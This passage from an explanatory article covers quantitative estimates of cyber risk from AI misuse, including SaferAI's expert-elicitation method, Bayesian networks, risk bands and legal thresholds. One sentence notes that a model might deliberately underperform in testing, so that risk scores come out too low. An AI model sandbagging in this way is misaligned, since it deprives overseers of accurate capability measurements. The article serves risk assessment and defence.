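The analyst then includes the number of criminal groups, how often each one attempts an attack, and the damage from a successful attack. Suppose AI also raises the chances of success at the three steps to 60%, 30% and 15%, which makes the overall chance of success 2.7%.

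| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 times |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2.7% | 2.7 times |
| Damage per success | $500 million | $600 million | 1.2 times |
| Expected annual damage | $100 million | $729 million | 7.3 times |

None of the four factors even triples, but the expected damage rises sevenfold because the increases multiply.

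### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI set out a way of making such estimates for AI:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage.
3. Estimate those factors for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, that measure relevant AI abilities.
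5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could do a particular benchmark task.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

Much of this would be familiar to a FAIR analyst. The number of attackers times the attempts each makes is the threat event frequency, the chance of success is susceptibility, and the damage is loss magnitude. SaferAI also uses PERT distributions for quantities such as damage. However, FAIR analysts usually measure one company's losses, while SaferAI estimates the worldwide damage from a type of attack. SaferAI also adds the baseline in the third step and the link to test results in the fourth and fifth.

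The baseline matters because a lot of cybercrime would happen without AI. In the payment example, AI is responsible for $629 million of the $729 million, an increase researchers call uplift. Murray and colleagues build their baselines from past attacks and ask a specialist to review them. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one specialist, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

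Updating the baseline will get harder. Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on a workshop of 22 experts, point out that attacks without AI will become difficult to identify as criminals use it routinely. Researchers may then have to measure uplift by comparing volunteers who have AI with volunteers who don't.

The estimates are reusable because they are tied to test results. Experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they imagine an AI system that can do that task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones, then estimate the factor for that system. When a developer releases a new model, an analyst can look up its score and find the risk estimate for that score, but the retailer would have to redo its FAIR estimates whenever it replaced the model behind its refund agent.

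### How the experts make their estimates

SaferAI collects these judgements with a procedure called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert first works alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. FAIR instead fixes this percentage at 90%. The experts then discuss their reasons with a facilitator and estimate everything again.

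The process is slow. A scenario with ten factors and five tasks requires 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so nine experts produce 900 over two rounds. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

The researchers then run the simulation separately for each expert, using only that person's estimates. This preserves disagreements that an average would hide. If half the experts expect $100 million of damage and the other half expect $10 billion, the average is $5.05 billion, though no expert expects that amount.

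### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It uses two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws for an AI system to find, exploit or fix.

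The nine human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other scenarios, the researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it. Amateur phishing had the largest increase. No single factor explained the results across all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main factor in any of them.

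To compare the factors, the researchers took the logarithm of each one's increase, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In the payment example, the chance of success accounts for half of the total increase:

log 2.7 / log 7.29 = 50%

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' stated reason was that current AI could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. Suppose the baseline for a ransom runs from $0.1 million to $10 million, with $1 million most likely, which gives a PERT mean of $2.35 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but gives a range of $0.6 million to $2 million, the mean falls by almost half,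 to $1.23 million. The lower damage estimates in these two scenarios are therefore poor evidence that AI makes those attackers less dangerous.

Murray and colleagues compared estimates from simulated and human experts on the small-business scenario. For probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so simulated estimates that were 50% lower for attackers, attempts and damage would make the total one-eighth as large. In the study's comparison, the increase in total risk estimated by human experts was sometimes more than ten times the simulated estimate.

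Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every task. The simulated experts sometimes predicted, implausibly, less risk from an AI system that could do harder tasks. Participants in the workshop also noted that using a language model to estimate how dangerous language models are is somewhat circular.

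The scenarios also leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system, which probably makes the estimates too high. If safeguards stopped nine in ten attackers from using the AI in the payment example, the uplift would be roughly $63 million instead of $629 million.

The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with relative judgements, such as which risks deserve attention first. These judgements still need care. The problem with narrow ranges affected some scenarios more than others, so comparing two safeguards within one scenario is safer than ranking the scenarios.

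Murray and colleagues describe a similar estimate for biology, Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which starts from a hypothetical trial instead of a benchmark. Righetti supposes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a dangerous pathogen, and estimates how much more likely this would make an epidemic started by a lone attacker. This estimate also depends heavily on the baseline, because going from 1% to 11% multiplies the number of capable people by 11, whereas going from 50% to 60% increases it by only a fifth.

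### When AI outgrows the benchmark

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in May 2024. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%, and the best score on BountyBench was 12.5%. Those scores are now more than a year old. Claude Mythos Preview's success at exploiting previously unknown flaws in operating systems suggests that most of Cybench's competition tasks were too easy for it by April 2026.

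Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from an AI system that could do every task in both benchmarks. These estimates were considerably higher than those for the AI of October 2025, and they are probably the better guide to today's strongest models.

Two models with perfect scores on a benchmark get the same risk estimate, even if one is far more capable than the other. A perfect score can also overstate the risk if the developer trained the model on the benchmark's tasks. SaferAI's rule is to use only benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum, but collecting the expert estimates takes weeks or months, and the models keep improving in the meantime. Moving to a harder benchmark requires another 900 estimates from the experts.

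Neither benchmark measures persuasion. This is a problem for the phishing scenario, which showed the largest uplift, because phishing depends on fooling people. The simulated experts had to infer how persuasive an AI system would be from how well it could hack.

### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which an arrow from one uncertain quantity to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. SaferAI uses one to combine the factors in each scenario. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge when the risk from an AI system has become intolerable.

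Most AI developers define that point in words, such as "meaningful" or "significant" help to attackers. Jackson and colleagues object that such words are open to interpretation, and that developers often compare a new model with earlier AI instead of with no AI. If five successive models each raise the risk by 20%, none looks alarming compared with the one before, but the fifth carries about 2.5 times the original risk.

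A network would replace the words with a probability that changes as evidence arrives. Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. They put the annual chance of a major attack at 5% if it does and 1% if it doesn't:

30% × 5% + 70% × 1% = 2.2%

They then run a test that detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. If the test is positive, the probability that the model has the ability rises:

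(30% × 80%) / (30% × 80% + 70% × 10%) = 77%

If the test is positive, the annual chance of a major attack rises to 4.1%. If it is negative, the chance falls to 1.3%, which is still above 1% because the test misses a fifth of dangerous models. A regulator with a 3% limit would act on the positive result.

The network can also include defences and the attacker's skill. Jackson and colleagues cite a phishing experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages from human experts. Only 12% clicked on links in ordinary phishing messages. A beginner using that system would therefore get 4.5 times as many clicks as with ordinary phishing, while an expert would mostly save time.

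Larger networks quickly become unmanageable. A quantity with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and there is little data for most of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it doesn't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to one another.

### Estimates in bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, settle for less precise estimates. According to Murray and colleagues, they place each scenario in a likelihood band and a severity band, which together give one of ten risk levels. The bands span orders of magnitude. To choose the likelihood band, an assessor multiplies the chance that an AI system has a capability, the chance that somebody misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. For example:

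50% × 10% × 2% = 0.1%

If the band runs from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300, doubling or halving any one of the assessor's guesses leaves the scenario in the same band, which fairly reflects how little the assessor knows. But two risks in the same tenfold likelihood and severity bands can have expected losses that differ almost a hundredfold. Still, these bands are better than the usual colour ratings, because each likelihood band has defined odds that evidence could contradict.

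The main strength of Wisakanto and colleagues' method is its search for hazards. They list an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, access to tools and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, an assessor asks what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. The assessor also looks for dangerous combinations, such as skill at planning combined with a poor understanding of the plans' side effects.

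SaferAI's search is narrower. For cyberattacks, its categories produce 560 combinations of attacker, target and method. The researchers kept nine, favouring attacks that were already common. This selection made the work possible but could leave out attacks that only AI would make practical. A broad search might produce more scenarios than anyone could estimate in detail. It would make sense to use bands for a first pass and save SaferAI's method for the worst scenarios.

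### Steps that succeed together

All of these estimates can be badly wrong if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that an AI system is very good at cyberattacks. If it is, each of three steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. The average chance for a single step is 18%, so an analyst who treats the steps as independent gets:

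18% × 18% × 18% = 0.6%

The correct figure is:

10% × (90%)³ + 90% × (10%)³ = 7.4%

The analyst's answer is too low by a factor of almost 13, even though the estimate for each step was right.

Adding parameters to a model makes the links between them harder to track. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, so five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume the parameters are independent.

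SaferAI avoids part of the problem by asking how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did, and by linking the factors to the same benchmark scores. But it doesn't model the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack when it succeeds more often. Errors in the scores can also affect several factors at once. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every factor that depends on its score will be too low.

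### Checking an estimate before a disaster

The natural way to check a forecasting model is to backtest it by comparing what it would have predicted with what happened. Flood insurers can do this with flood records. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and the estimates are meant to prevent the events that would provide one.

Researchers can still check individual steps. They could publish a prediction about how much AI will help novices with one stage of an attack, then test it in a trial, as Murray and colleagues hope to do. One of their risk models also forecasts that once AI can do all of BountyBench, there will be a substantial rise per criminal group in ransomware attacks that both encrypt and steal files. Security firms should be able to see an increase that large, and the model needs revising if it doesn't appear. Even if attacks do increase, AI may not be the cause, since criminals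 and defenders change their methods for other reasons.

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect an estimate most. When factors multiply, a 10% error in any of them changes the total by 10%, so the analyst should focus on narrowing the widest ranges. If the damage from a payment attack is known to within 20% but the number of criminal groups could be anywhere from 5 to 50, refining the damage estimate will help little. Sensitivity analysis can show that a conclusion is fragile, but a result that barely changes when the inputs vary may still be wrong.

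Participants in the workshop also favoured building several risk models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on which measures work best may matter more than agreement on the total. That is true when the budget is fixed, but the total matters when deciding how much to spend. For example, one model might put annual damage at $100 million and another at $2 billion, while both rank the same safeguard first. If the safeguard costs $200 million a year and halves the damage, it would prevent $50 million of damage a year under the first model and $1 billion under the second, so it would be worth buying only if the second model is right.

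### Exposed disagreements and false precision

Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two experts may both say that AI gives criminals "significant" help, even though one means 20% more damage and the other means ten times as much. If they estimate each factor, they may find that they disagree only about the number of attackers, and can look for evidence on that.

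Some workshop participants worried that detailed models create a false sense of accuracy. In the payment example, suppose experts are 90% sure that the true increase in each of the four factors is between half and twice their estimate. If their errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the 90% range for the total increase runs from a quarter of the estimate to four times it, since 2 to the power of √4 is 4. The 7.3-fold increase could then be from about 1.8-fold to 29-fold, and expected damage with AI from $180 million to $2.9 billion.

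That range is wide but still useful, because it implies that AI makes the attack a more serious threat. But if all four errors have the same cause, the total could be off by a factor of 16, and the analyst couldn't be sure that AI increases the damage at all. Analysts can avoid false precision by publishing the range and the reasons behind it.

Workshop participants suggested that only trusted bodies should see the most sensitive details, because publishing them could help attackers. Outsiders might then see only the total, without the individual estimates they would need to challenge it.

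### Meeting the legal thresholds

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to modelling and estimating systemic risks from their most advanced models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues describe as risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

This line sets the size of the event but not a numerical limit on its probability. US aviation guidance sets both. A failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Choosing an equivalent figure for AI means deciding how much risk the public should bear, which can't be calculated with a risk model.

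SaferAI's main output is the expected damage from a type of attack over a year, so it also doesn't correspond directly to the California line, which is $1 billion from a single event. If AI helps criminals commit 100,000 thefts of $20,000 each in a year, the annual damage is $2 billion, but no single theft comes near $1 billion. An attack with a 1% annual chance of causing $10 billion in damage could cross the line, yet its expected damage is only $100 million a year. The uncertainty ranges don't solve this, because they show how unsure the experts are about the average, not how bad a single year could be. A developer would need to estimate the probability of an individual event above $1 billion, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme losses separately.

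It is also unclear who should produce the estimates. Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them. Participants also raised concerns about any organisation that both advises and audits a developer. They generally agreed that a major new model or a novel attack should prompt an update before the next scheduled review.

Any total will be too low if it leaves out a scenario, as with the Rasmussen report's fault trees. A low total therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe, but one well-supported scenario with an unacceptable probability is enough reason for the developer to add safeguards or delay a release.
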